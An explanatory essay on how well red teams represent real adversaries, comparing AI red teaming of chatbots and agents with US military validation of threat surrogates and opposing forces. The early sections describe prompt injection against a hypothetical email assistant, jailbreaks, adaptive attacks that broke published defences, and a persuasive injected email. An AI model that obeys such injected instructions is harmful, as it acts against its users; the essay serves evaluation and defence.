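# Making Red Teams Representative of Real Adversaries

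## What a red team stands in for

Red teaming is attacking a system on its owner's behalf to show the owner how it would fare against an enemy. The red team, which carries out the attack, can be people or a program. Armies developed the practice, computer security adopted it, and AI developers now use it to test chatbots and AI agents (systems that can take actions such as sending messages or running code). In each setting, the red team substitutes for somebody else. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes a red team as people with authority to emulate a potential adversary's capabilities. The University at Albany (2019) defines the team as a "surrogate adversary". The plainer word "stand-in" covers anyone or anything in this role, whether staff, contractors, volunteers, an attack program, or a file of recorded attacks.

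Suppose a company gives its employees an AI assistant that can read and summarise their email and send messages for them. The company is mainly worried about a criminal group that wants to redirect its payments. A red team tests the assistant and reports that no attack succeeded. The assistant might resist the criminals too, or the testers might have only replayed old attacks from a public list, given up after an afternoon, or never tried to redirect a payment. The result is consistent with any of these, so readers need to know what kind of attacker the team's attempts represented.

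Which attacker a red team stands in for can change the result a great deal, as a test in CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* shows. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, gave simulated office tasks to an agent that ran on an October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude model. The strongest attack already in the public test set succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the tasks to write new attacks for that model, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had held back. The model is old now, but it was the same in both tests, and only the attacker differed.

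Tests of AI systems mostly concern two kinds of attack, which *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes by who attacks whom. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in material that the system reads, such as a web page or a file, to make the system act against its user. The email assistant faces prompt injection, because its users are honest employees and the criminals only have to write to them. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) cites a flaw of this kind, open to attack by email, for which Microsoft issued a public security notice in 2025.

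Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the attack achieved its defined goal. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that this rate means little until the testers state a threat model, which describes what counts as success, which goals the attackers pursue, and what resources and information they have. A rate of zero for the email assistant therefore applies only to the goals and conditions chosen for the test.

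### Three questions a test can answer

The company might want to know whether anyone could make the assistant misdirect a payment, whether this criminal group would succeed in doing so, or whether its own security staff would notice an attempt and stop it in time. People use "red teaming" for tests of all three, although these tests need different attackers.

One working attack proves that a system can be broken, whether the attacker is a criminal, a student or a search algorithm. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red teaming an "existence proof". CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports such proofs from a public contest, in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models and found at least one successful attack on every model.

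Nasr and colleagues also ask only whether a defence can be broken, and say they are not studying how hard that is. They follow an old rule of cryptography, which is to assume that the enemy knows the design and has ample computing power. Using attacks tuned to each defence, they broke 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers for most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero. This kind of test needs the strongest attacker available, whether or not that attacker is realistic. If even that attacker fails, the owner has some reassurance but no proof, since a better attack may exist.

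Whether a given attacker would succeed depends on facts about that attacker, such as its goal and its persistence. In CAISI's tests, the average success rate across five malicious tasks was 57%, but the rates for individual tasks ranged from well below that to well above it, and stealing large amounts of data rarely worked. When CAISI tried each attack 25 times instead of once, the average rose to 80%. Which of the two figures applies to the criminal group depends on how many emails it can send before it gives up or somebody blocks it. Testers have to learn this by studying the group, because work on the model won't reveal it.

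Testing the defenders requires a different kind of realism, because the attack has to look real to the people and software on watch. NIST's *red team exercise* entry requires a simulated attack under real-world conditions. An attack can break a system without escaping notice. In *LLMail-Inject*, a public contest against a simulated email assistant, around 29,000 distinct prompts made the assistant take the forbidden action, but only about 3,000 of them also got past the defences. Those defences were automatic, and the organisers imposed no penalty for failed attempts, so contestants could make many obvious attempts. A criminal group that fears discovery might instead send a few careful messages over several weeks. A security team that catches the contestants may still miss that group, and a tester who attacks as the contestants did will not find this out.

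### How AI testing got the name

The "red" in "red team" refers to an enemy because the term has a military origin. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for its opponent. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s, the National Security Agency applied the idea to computers by having independent evaluators attack classified systems as an intruder might. Some AI developers used the term before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and it became common in the field after that.

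Computer security has separate names for activities that AI testers tend to treat as one. Vulnerability hunting looks for any flaw by any means and produces a list of things to fix. Penetration testing is more disciplined, and the NIST text in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8* describes skilled people who go beyond automated scanning and can measure how well a system resists intruders within set limits of time, resources and skill. In adversary emulation, the team picks a particular attacker and carries out that attacker's documented methods in a realistic order. Only emulation is designed to show the company anything about its criminal group. A penetration test could show how far a competent intruder gets in, say, two weeks, which is useful but may not describe anyone who actually intends to attack. NIST's control *CA-8 Penetration Testing* adds red team exercises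 that extend the test to the organisation's ability to defend itself.

Much of what is called AI red teaming is vulnerability hunting. Majumdar and colleagues' working definition is structured testing to identify flaws in AI systems, usually in a controlled setting with the developer's help. It does not mention an adversary. Practitioners also disagree about what red teaming is. In interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), testers at outsourcing firms described their job as simulating an adversary, while a risk manager likened it to moderating harmful content in advance. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) call the emulation of adversaries the defining feature of red teaming and complain that AI red teams often leave their threat models implicit. Researchers also find this gap when they compare published work on red teaming in AI and cybersecurity.

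Vulnerability hunting may well be the best use of the money for a developer who wants to find bugs and fix them before a release. But it is a mistake to read its results as a forecast of what criminals will do.

### The stand-ins closest to hand

A convenient proxy is a stand-in that testers choose because it is available or cheap, without checking how it differs from the adversary. Five are common in AI testing, and each has an obvious attraction:

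- In-house staff already know the product and have access to it, and the company can start tomorrow without showing an unreleased system to outsiders.
- Paid crowdworkers are available in large numbers at short notice, and a simple task needs little training.
- Prize competitors cost little per attack because the organiser pays for success. Croft, in *Agent Red-Teaming*, reports 1.8 million attempts on 22 AI agents for $171,000 in bounties, which is under ten cents an attempt before the cost of running the contest.
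- Fixed prompt sets run at the push of a button and put the same test to every model, so the scores are easy to compare.
- Optimisation attacks that need a model's internals (its parameters, and the calculations it performs on them) replace human ingenuity with a search program that researchers can leave running and repeat exactly.

Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 examples of AI red teaming, of which 190 described automated methods and 38 manual ones. Participants ranged from crowdworkers to licensed professionals, and time limits from thirty minutes to two weeks. The researchers also had one AI model attack five others 22,500 times, varying only the wording of its instructions. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples of harm and less often when they spelled out a definition of harm. So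 a stand-in for a real adversary consists of a person or program together with its instructions, and changing either can change the result.

Some differences between a red team and a real attacker are easy to see. One well-known optimisation attack refines a string of 20 tokens (words or fragments of words) over 500 steps, with 512 queries to the target at each step, for a total of 256,000 queries. A criminal who can only send email to the company does not have that many tries, and cannot inspect the model's internals unless its developer has published them. Armed forces make this kind of comparison formally, validating a stand-in for an enemy weapon before they rely on it in a test, while AI testers often leave the comparison to the reader.

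### Two directions of error

A stand-in weaker than the real adversary gives false assurance. Nasr and colleagues tested two defences that try to keep a model's attention on the user's request. Fixed attacks from a standard benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but a search program that adjusted its attacks to the defence succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Abdelnabi and colleagues found a smaller gap with a model its makers had trained specifically to resist prompt injection. Attacks from existing benchmarks succeeded less than 5% of the time, while prompts replayed from the researchers' contest succeeded 32% of the time.

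Some of these gaps are weaker evidence than others. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that the highest success rate on a small open model, averaged across defences, rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with attacks that changed in response to results. But the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on a subset of 40 vulnerable cases, so the choice of cases may account for part of the rise. Still, the gap is in the same direction in all these studies, and an owner who relied on the lower figures would have deployed the system with too little protection.

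A red team that is too strong, or merely different from the real adversary, directs money and effort to the wrong defences. This error gets less attention than using a red team that is too weak. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University gives the example of a bank vault. A red team with lockpicks and rope can test the building against a cat burglar, but it will learn little about a con artist who persuades an employee to open the door.

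Suppose the email assistant's red team uses an optimisation attack that produces gibberish, and the company responds by buying a gibberish filter. Criminals might write in ordinary English, which the filter would miss. One successful entry in the *LLMail-Inject* contest was a chatty note from a supposed colleague, offering pizza and beer in return for a favour. Criminals might also ignore the assistant and send a forged invoice straight to the accounts department. Sinha and colleagues stress that attackers take the easiest route, whether or not it runs through the AI, and they criticise AI red teams for overlooking easier paths to the same end. Testers can make this mistake without noticing if they assume that an adversary shares their own values, goals and way of making decisions, which the University at Albany glossary calls mirror-imaging.

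Someone who follows Nasr and colleagues could reply that overestimating an attacker is the safer mistake, because methods spread and a defence that holds against the strongest attack should hold against weaker ones. This seems right when a defence is cheap and covers many attacks. It is less convincing when the company has to choose between defences, such as a better filter on the assistant and a rule that staff confirm every change of bank details by telephone. Testing the model against a very strong attack doesn't show how much the telephone call would help, so the company needs to know what the criminals it faces would probably do.

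A single stand-in can also be stronger than the real adversary in some ways and weaker in others. The *LLMail-Inject* contestants knew how the defences worked and could fail as often as they liked, which probably gave them an advantage over the criminal group. But they didn't have to learn who the company's suppliers were or get money out of a bank account before anyone noticed, and the group, which would have to do both, may be good at it. The contestants' success rate could therefore overestimate or underestimate the group's, and a larger contest of the same design would not show which.

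## How the US military validates a stand-in for an enemy weapon

The US military often can't get an enemy's equipment to test new weapons against, so it uses stand-ins, such as a target drone that flies like an enemy cruise missile, a transmitter that imitates an enemy radar, or a computer model. The military calls any of these a threat representation, and it calls a physical or human substitute a surrogate. Officials decide whether to buy weapons partly on the results of these tests, so the Pentagon has written rules for showing how closely a stand-in matches the real threat and for deciding whether the match is good enough.

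The rules apply mainly to operational testing, in which trained crews use the finished system under realistic conditions, and to live fire testing, which exposes the system to real munitions and other attacks. Each service has a test agency that runs its operational tests. A Pentagon office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), oversees the programmes on a list it keeps.

The U.S. Navy's *Validation of Navy Threat Simulators, Targets and Digital Threat Models and Simulations* (2017) describes three steps, each carried out by a different party. The developer of a stand-in verifies that it meets its specification. The service then validates it by establishing how closely it matches the threat. Finally, the test agency decides separately whether that match is close enough for a particular test, and accredits the stand-in if it is.

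### The threat document

The procedure starts with what the intelligence services know about the enemy. *Missile Defense* (2019), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes this stage. For a large weapons programme, the main document is a Validated Online Lifecycle Threat report, or VOLT, which covers an adversary's strategy and tactics, its present and projected forces, and the performance of its weapons. It draws on a library of about 300 modules on subjects such as electronic warfare and air-to-air missiles, with projections 20 years ahead. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) then checks that the report includes complete and appropriate intelligence, fits the existing evidence and follows accepted methods of analysis. An engineer modelling a particular missile needs a more detailed document that gives the missile's size,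 performance and appearance to a sensor.

The Navy's instruction requires programmes to use only threat data that have gone through naval intelligence for validation. This makes it harder for a developer to design against a version of the enemy that suits its product.

The threat document also has to cover future threats. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) requires testers to use the latest intelligence and to represent the threats expected within a programme's life cycle. A radar that will serve for thirty years therefore has to be tested against some jammers that no enemy has built yet. A stand-in for one of these can only match a forecast, so even an exact match may differ from the jammer an enemy eventually builds.

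### Choosing the threats and their attributes

No stand-in copies everything about an enemy weapon, and it doesn't need to. For example, a target drone's heat matters a great deal in testing a heat-seeking missile but hardly at all in testing one that follows a radar beam. Under DOT&E's guidance document *Threat Representation*, planners first identify the threats that a system is likely to face at the time and place of its use. They then estimate which attributes of those threats will most affect the system's performance, with help from technical and tactical experts if necessary. An error at this stage can survive careful later work, because engineers may measure the wrong attribute very accurately.

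It can be hard to tell in advance which attributes matter. GAO found that intelligence officials wanted the Missile Defense Agency, which develops defences against ballistic missiles, to specify which facts it needed about a new missile, because a full assessment takes so much labour. The agency replied that it might not know what was essential when it made the request, and preferred to have everything. Both positions seem reasonable, but requesting everything creates a long backlog of assessments.

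Testers have to choose how the enemy uses its weapons, as well as which weapons it has. The Department of Defense's *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (Manual 5000.99, 2024) requires them to represent the adversary's "most likely and most dangerous validated courses of action". For example, an enemy might usually try to jam a ship's radar from a distance, and only rarely attack it with missiles, drones and jamming all at once. Testers who ran only the usual attack could miss the one that would sink the ship, but if they ran only the rare attack, they would learn little about how the crew copes with the usual one. Both courses of action must be validated, so even the most dangerous one has to come from intelligence rather than a tester's imagination.

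The manual's list of what testers should represent extends beyond missiles and guns to the number and density of enemy weapons, a crowded and hostile radio spectrum, chemical and biological agents, threats to satellites that the system being tested depends on, attacks that use AI, and cyberattacks carried out by a certified military red team. When analysts lack details about a specific enemy system, the risk assessment that sets the scope of testing should consider a family of similar threats. This makes the stand-in less exact, but testers might otherwise have to leave the threat out.

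DOT&E's guidance also forbids testers from omitting a threat to a space system just because the system wasn't designed to resist it. Testers had long assumed that nobody would attack satellites and other space systems, and DOT&E no longer accepts that assumption. The rule makes sense because the enemy chooses how to attack, whatever the designers planned for. The same rule would stop the email assistant's developer from leaving out an attack just because nobody had built a defence against it.

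### An order of preference

The same guidance ranks the possible stand-ins for tests of space systems:

1. Testers should use the actual enemy system whenever possible. If they don't have one, the service should try to develop or buy it well before the test.
2. If using the real system is impractical, breaks US policy or creates unacceptable risks, they should use a realistic surrogate that the test agency has accredited.
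3. If no such surrogate is available either, they should use an accredited computer simulation of the threat.
4. As a last resort, they may use a "white card", which simply declares an effect. An umpire might tell a crew that its satellite link has just failed, for example.

A white card can show whether the crew notices a backup channel and how long it takes to switch. It can't show whether the enemy would have succeeded in cutting the link, because the umpire has already decided that. A simulation can calculate whether the enemy would have succeeded, but the result depends on what its builders knew about the enemy system. A surrogate exposes the system under test to a physical signal or object, and using the enemy's actual equipment also removes any doubt about whether the hardware is a close enough match.

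Even when the equipment is real, the threat also depends on how the enemy uses it. A captured jammer that American technicians leave running at full power in an open field poses a different threat from one that an enemy crew hides and switches on at a chosen moment. DOT&E therefore asks for a realistic layout and sequence of attacks, preferably directed by an opposing-force commander.

The Test and Evaluation Threat Resource Activity (TETRA), which DOT&E and the DIA have run jointly since 2000, does much of the work of supplying stand-ins. It helps obtain foreign equipment, provides intelligence to people who build surrogates, and oversees validation. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Threat Resource Activity* reports that TETRA supported 14 joint and service validation efforts in the 2025 fiscal year, including work for the F-35 fighter and the B-21 bomber. TETRA also monitored or coordinated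 dozens of attempts to acquire foreign equipment, and listed the 50 highest priorities for the following year.

TETRA's Threat Systems Database holds details of more than 2,000 threat representations, targets, simulations and pieces of foreign equipment, along with information on about 3,380 threats. It helps test planners find out what already exists. A stand-in that worked well in one test may need more work before the next, or be unsuitable for it, so the database's size doesn't show how many stand-ins are ready for use.

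### Measuring and recording the differences

The Navy's 2017 instruction is a good guide to how validation works. It was due to expire in July 2022 unless the Navy reissued or extended it, so it is safer to treat it as a description of the method than as proof of the current rule. The general approach has continued, and in fiscal 2025 TETRA was still overseeing checks of how surrogates differ from the threats they represent.

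Under the instruction, someone independent of the stand-in's developer leads the validation and is responsible for the report. The developer may have spent years on the device and has an interest in a favourable result. But an outsider would struggle without the developer's knowledge, so the team also includes experts from the developer, the Navy's technical centres, the test community, TETRA and the office that pays for the work.

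An analyst from the Office of Naval Intelligence or another suitable agency also helps write and review the report, to make sure that the team has described the threat correctly. Without this check, engineers could measure their own device precisely but compare it with an outdated description of the enemy's.

The team validates the stand-in after its final configuration has finished acceptance testing, using measurements from that testing or from verification. The Navy wants the team to form while the developer is still building the stand-in, so that tests the developer has to run anyway can supply much of the data. The team's report has to list how the stand-in's characteristics and performance differ from the current approved intelligence on the threat, and explain how those differences might affect a test. A single score for realism would not meet this requirement and would be of little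 help to the people planning the test.

Several parties then review and approve the report, including the intelligence agency and TETRA. TETRA's approval means someone independent has overseen the process and that the intelligence was accurate, current and from an authorised source.

### A jammer that is too slow

An invented example shows why testers need the list of differences. Suppose the Navy is testing a ship's radar that hops between frequencies to escape jamming. The enemy's jammer, which drowns out a radar with noise, needs 10 milliseconds to find the radar's new frequency and retune. The Navy's surrogate jammer has the same power but needs 50 milliseconds.

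If the radar stays on each frequency for 40 milliseconds, it changes frequency before the surrogate has retuned, so the surrogate never jams it. The enemy's jammer would retune in 10 milliseconds and jam the radar for the other 30, or 75% of the time. In the test, the radar would therefore appear immune to a jammer that would make it useless for most of a real engagement.

How much the difference matters depends on the radar's hopping speed, as the same calculation shows for three speeds. The calculation assumes that neither jammer can guess the next frequency.

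| Time the radar stays on each frequency | Share of time jammed by the surrogate | Share of time jammed by the enemy's jammer |
|---|---|---|
| 200 milliseconds | 75% | 95% |
| 40 milliseconds | 0% | 75% |
| 8 milliseconds | 0% | 0% |

The surrogate is still useful for some tests. If testers hold the radar on one frequency, retuning speed no longer matters, and they can measure the distance at which the jammer's power hides an approaching aircraft. Testing the radar while it hops can also reveal a weakness, since a radar that fails against the slower jammer is unlikely to do better against the faster one. But if the radar succeeds at 40 milliseconds, testers still don't know whether hopping would defeat the enemy's jammer.

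The testers might try to get around the problem by slowing the radar down. If the radar stayed on each frequency for 200 milliseconds, the surrogate would jam it 75% of the time, the same share the enemy's jammer would achieve if the radar stayed for 40 milliseconds. This would give the crew some practice with a badly jammed radar. However, each burst of noise would last 150 milliseconds instead of 30, and the radar might lose track of an aircraft during a long burst when it could have kept track of it through several short ones. The validation team would have to explain this difference too.

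### Why a validated stand-in still needs accreditation

Even an accurate validation report on the slow jammer would not settle whether the Navy should use it, because the report would support using the jammer in the test of distance and rejecting it in the test of hopping at 40 milliseconds. For this reason, the Navy's instruction states that a validation report doesn't authorise anyone to test with the stand-in. For operational tests, the commander of the Navy's test force reviews the report and decides whether to accredit the stand-in for the intended use.

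The people who have to rely on the results make the decision. DOT&E's separate guidance on simulations requires the test agency to set the criteria a model has to meet, and to make its own assessment before accrediting the model. The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024), or Manual 5000.102, adds that the agency should write its accreditation plan at the beginning of the process, including how much uncertainty it will accept. An agency that waited until it had seen the results would be tempted to accept whatever accuracy the model had achieved. DOT&E also monitors validation, and it approves the use of every threat and surrogate when it approves the test plan.

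Accreditation doesn't carry over to the next test. Under the Navy's instruction, a new use for a stand-in, a modification to it, or a new intelligence assessment may require an amended report or a new validation. If analysts learned that the enemy's jammer could retune in 4 milliseconds, for example, the radar that hops every 8 milliseconds would no longer be safe. The enemy would jam it half the time, while the stand-in would still never jam it. The Navy would have to revise the report before relying on the test, even though neither the stand-in nor the radar had changed.

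The Navy has historically not required validation for targets that sailors use only for training. Before a programme can test a weapon against one of these targets, the target has to go through the full validation process, which the programme must start and pay for. The exemption for training seems sensible, because a drone can be good enough for gunnery practice without resembling any particular enemy weapon. But the work and cost of validation give programmes some reason to look for a target that has already been validated, whether or not it is the best match.

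### Simulations that go beyond the data

Engineers could try to fill the gap that the slow jammer leaves with a simulation. They would measure the radar against the surrogate, build a computer model that reproduces the results, and then set the model's retuning time to 10 milliseconds. But their measurements would cover only jammers that take 50 milliseconds or longer to retune, so the model's result for the faster jammer would be an extrapolation and might miss effects that occur only at high speed.

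Manual 5000.102 requires testers to plan their live tests so that the model extrapolates as little as possible. Where they have no live data, they must discuss the model's results in terms of its limitations, and the lack of data may rule out accreditation for those conditions. They can also validate a model in parts, for example by checking the jammer's receiver in a laboratory and its transmitter at sea, as long as they also check the connections between the parts.

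The manual allows extrapolation that rests on physical law or other well-established knowledge. In the example, engineers could probably calculate how the jammer's power falls with distance and trust the result far beyond their measurements. They would have much less reason to trust a calculation of how the radar's operators react to a kind of jamming they have never seen.

Engineers are also not allowed to validate a model with the data they used to build or adjust it. A model will agree with measurements its builders adjusted it to fit, so this agreement is poor evidence of how well it matches anything else.

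The manual distinguishes statistical uncertainty, which comes from random variation and shrinks with more samples, from systematic uncertainty, which comes from a constant error and doesn't shrink. For example, if the intelligence about the enemy's retuning speed is wrong, running the simulation ten thousand times will make the result more precise but won't correct the error. Reports have to estimate both kinds, by rough calculation if necessary, and explain what the uncertainty means for the intended use. The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation for T&E Guidebook* (2025) gives further guidance.

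These rules are demanding but leave much to judgement. The manual sets no general limit on how far a model may extrapolate, and DOT&E can let a programme run a simulation for the official results before it is accredited. Some extrapolation beyond live data is hard to avoid, because some threats can't be fully recreated in a live test. For example, TETRA is developing a model of an anti-satellite weapon because security, safety and policy all restrict live testing. A simulation may be the best evidence available for such threats, but it may still be weak.

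### What the manuals cover for AI

The Department of Defense issued a separate manual for AI, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), on the same day in December as its manuals on survivability and simulation. The manual applies to weapons and other military systems that contain AI. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples. A typical example is a program that identifies vehicles in aerial photographs.

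Live fire tests of these systems have to include several kinds of attack on the AI itself. Data poisoning is tampering with the data that developers use to train or check a model. Evasion is deceiving a working model so that it gives a wrong result or fails to do its job. The manual also lists interrogation, or questioning a system to get information from it, and extraction, which it defines as using AI to retrieve specific information from data. It refers readers to the general manual on survivability for the test procedures.

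As issued, the manual excludes reinforcement learning (training by reward), generative AI and other advanced types of AI, so it has no finished procedure for testing chatbots and AI agents. The department promised to add these types when test procedures for them mature. The manual's definition of evasion is broad enough to describe a prompt injection, but a military version of the email assistant would still fall outside the manual because the assistant runs on a generative model.

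Some of the manual's practices would carry over easily, though. Testers have to keep an independent set of test data that the developers never see and that shares no examples with the training data. It has to represent real operations and include conditions missing from the training data, and it should grow over time. The developer of the email assistant could do the same with a collection of attack emails. To make the collection representative as well as secret, the developer would need to know something about what the criminals send. For a weapon, the threat document provides that kind of information.

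### Slow intelligence and a smaller test office

Validation depends on timely intelligence, and GAO's 2019 audit of missile defence found that it often arrived late. Foreign ballistic missile tests had risen from about 70 in 2005 to nearly 180 in 2016, and each new missile added to the demand for assessments. A detailed assessment of one missile took months, sometimes a year or more. Meanwhile, the Missile Defense Agency had made design decisions for some of its systems using threat assessments written between 2014 and 2016.

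The agency wanted new threat modules every year, while department policy required them only every two years. Two of the intelligence centres that write the modules said the yearly schedule was unrealistic with the staff they had. The agency had made the backlog worse by ranking its requests about countries separately from its requests about missiles. Many of the same analysts worked on both, and they couldn't tell which request mattered most.

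GAO also found that the DIA had been unable to validate the computer models of enemy missiles that the Missile Defense Agency used to design and test its defences. The Pentagon had given the Missile Defense Agency unusual freedom from its normal purchasing rules, and the agency considered the choice of threat parameters its own responsibility. The intelligence services therefore saw little of how it used their work. GAO warned that flaws or bias in the models might go undetected. The Pentagon agreed with all three of GAO's recommendations, including one to have the models validated. A major programme can therefore go for years without meeting an existing validation requirement.

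More recently, the office that oversees testing, DOT&E, has shrunk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the cuts in May 2025 in the Department of Defense memo *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), which cites an internal review that found redundant and non-essential functions. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that DOT&E fell from 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025 to 30 in June, then recovered to 45 by January 2026. Its oversight list fell from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025.

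Counts of the original staff vary. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reported 82 civilians before the order, while a letter from members of Congress, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), gives 126 authorised posts. Both report a reduction to 30.

The remaining staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, or programmes in fields they didn't know well. They thought this made it more likely that troops would receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. A halt to a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months. But GAO also found that the changes had streamlined some processes.

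These findings are about oversight in general and don't show that any particular stand-in has become less realistic. But DOT&E approves the threats used in each test plan on its list, and a reviewer who has too many programmes and knows little about jammers is less likely to ask how fast the stand-in retunes.

It has also become harder for outsiders to check. According to the letter from Congress, DOT&E had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website by the end of July 2026. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) also reports the removal. One of those annual reports includes a chapter in which TETRA describes its 14 validation efforts.

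## How opposing forces are built and where they fall short

The Navy's surrogate jammer takes 50 milliseconds to retune, whatever the radar does. An enemy crew whose jamming wasn't working could instead move closer or launch a missile. A weapon surrogate can't make that kind of decision, so armies also maintain opposing forces, which are military units trained and equipped to fight as the enemy in exercises. The U.S. Army's *TTC Student Handbook* (2020) defines an opposing force as a "non-cooperative, free-thinking" adversary. Its commander tries to win and can change plans when the unit in training does something unexpected.

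This freedom makes the stand-in harder to check. Engineers can compare a replica jammer with intelligence on the real one and list the differences in a validation report. They can't check a commander's decision, such as attacking at night, in the same way. Somebody has to judge whether the real enemy would have thought of the attack and been able to carry it out. If the attack succeeds and ruins the exercise, the people in charge have an incentive to judge it unrealistic.

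### Who decides how the enemy fights

The Army's programme is based on Regulation 350-2, the U.S. Army's *Operational Environment and Opposing Force Program* (2015), which applies to the active Army, the National Guard and the Reserve. The intelligence staff of the Army's Training and Doctrine Command (TRADOC G-2) runs the programme, as it explains in *OEE Red Diamond MAY16* (2016). Its analysts study regular armies, irregular forces, criminal organisations and terrorism, and use the results to write manuals on how an opposing force should organise and fight. G-2 also approves the manuals, so a unit preparing for an exercise doesn't design its own enemy. But a particular opposing force may lack the equipment or the freedom to follow the manuals.

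An opposing force's equipment tends to lag behind the fighting it should represent. More than 100 leaders discussed this problem at a conference in early 2024, according to the U.S. Army. Working groups compared the opposing force with recent fighting in Ukraine and Israel and drew up ten recommendations. The groups wanted better drones and electronic warfare equipment to reflect Russian tactics, and more anti-tank missiles for soldiers on foot. One analyst pointed out that racing drones, which hobbyists developed, now fly at over 80 miles an hour in combat. The recommendations went to senior leaders, who would decide whether the Army's training centres should adopt them.

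### One enemy, a composite, or several

When the Army began its programme in 1976, the opposing force copied a single enemy, the Soviet army. Soldiers who train against a copy learn details specific to that enemy, such as the order in which a Soviet regiment's units arrive and what its vehicles look like from a distance. If they then fight a different enemy, much of this knowledge is wasted, and some of the habits they learned may be dangerous.

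After the Soviet Union collapsed, the US Army had no obvious single enemy to copy, so it created a composite one. The foreword to its *Opposing Force Operations* (2004) justifies the change by arguing that nobody can predict exactly what kind of conflict the Army will face. Dunn (2020), an intelligence specialist at TRADOC G-2, explains that analysts reviewed the tactics of states and armed groups around the world and kept the best practices. They also wanted an enemy that could challenge every task a US brigade might have to perform, and they had never found a single real force that could.

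A composite opposing force combines the best practices of several adversaries, so it represents an enemy that does not exist. A brigade might face an opponent with one country's artillery, another's drones and a militia's skill at hiding among civilians. Beating it is good evidence of general competence. But real armies also have shortages, bad habits and rigid procedures. The composite leaves these out by design, so soldiers don't learn to exploit them. The brigade may also train for weeks against a combination of threats it will never meet.

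More recently the Army has moved back towards named enemies. Ian Sullivan, TRADOC's deputy chief of staff for intelligence, told the 2024 conference that the Army's chief of staff had wanted soldiers to know China's army as they once knew the Soviets. G-2 planned separate manuals on the tactics of Russia, North Korea, China and Iran. Dunn recommends these manuals for mission rehearsals and for units that expect to meet a particular enemy, but prefers the composite for general training, because one country's tactics may not give a brigade practice in everything it has to do. The named manuals also rely on predictions of how each country would fight the US Army, so an opposing force that follows them faithfully may still fight differently from the real enemy.

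Using each model for a different purpose seems sensible. The company that owns the email assistant has a similar choice. Attacks that combine the best techniques of many groups would test the assistant harder, but the company would learn more about its likely losses from attacks modelled on the criminal group.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

The best-known dispute over how much freedom to give an opposing force concerns Millennium Challenge 2002, an experiment with a scenario set in 2007. More than 13,500 US service members took part, and live troops and ships were combined with 42 linked computer models. According to U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, the experiment was meant to assess whether a joint task force could carry out "rapid decisive operations", a concept for winning quickly with the help of a broad analysis of the enemy's military, political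 and economic systems.

Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded Red, the opposing force in Millennium Challenge 2002, playing a rogue general in a Gulf state. He described the exercise in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), which the Pentagon partly declassified in 2024. He expected Blue, the American side, to intercept his communications, so he sent sensitive orders by courier and had control towers signal to aircraft with lights. Blue then issued an ultimatum that expired on 27 July. Van Riper, who had twice tried and failed to open talks, decided to strike first. According to Jones, in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*, missiles from commercial ships and radio-silent aircraft overwhelmed the fleet's defences and sank 19 ships, including an aircraft carrier, within ten minutes.

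The controllers ruled that Blue had lost only four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. Van Riper writes that the controllers reached this ruling by working backwards from the smallest fleet Blue needed to continue.

General Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, gave his side to reporters that September, in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). He agreed that Red had sunk the fleet, but blamed two faults in the simulation. First, the live ships had to use training lanes close to the coast, and the software moved the simulated ships to the same positions, within sight of the shore, when the Navy would normally have kept them over the horizon. Second, the staff had switched off some of the simulated ships' self-defence systems because the ships had begun firing at commercial traffic.

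These are serious objections. Van Riper's report addresses a different one, that the software hadn't let Blue's missiles shoot down missiles launched from aircraft. A retired Navy officer recalculated the losses without any hits from the air-launched missiles, which spared only one ship, a cruiser. The recalculation doesn't account for the fleet's position or its disabled defences, so the 19 sunken ships are a poor forecast of a real battle.

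The attack did reveal a weakness in how Blue handled warnings, separate from any software problem. On 15 July, Blue's own analysts had reported that Red seemed to be practising a simultaneous missile and aircraft strike on an important American ship. On 26 July, Red rehearsed with about two-thirds of the aircraft it planned to use, and Van Riper saw no reaction from Blue.

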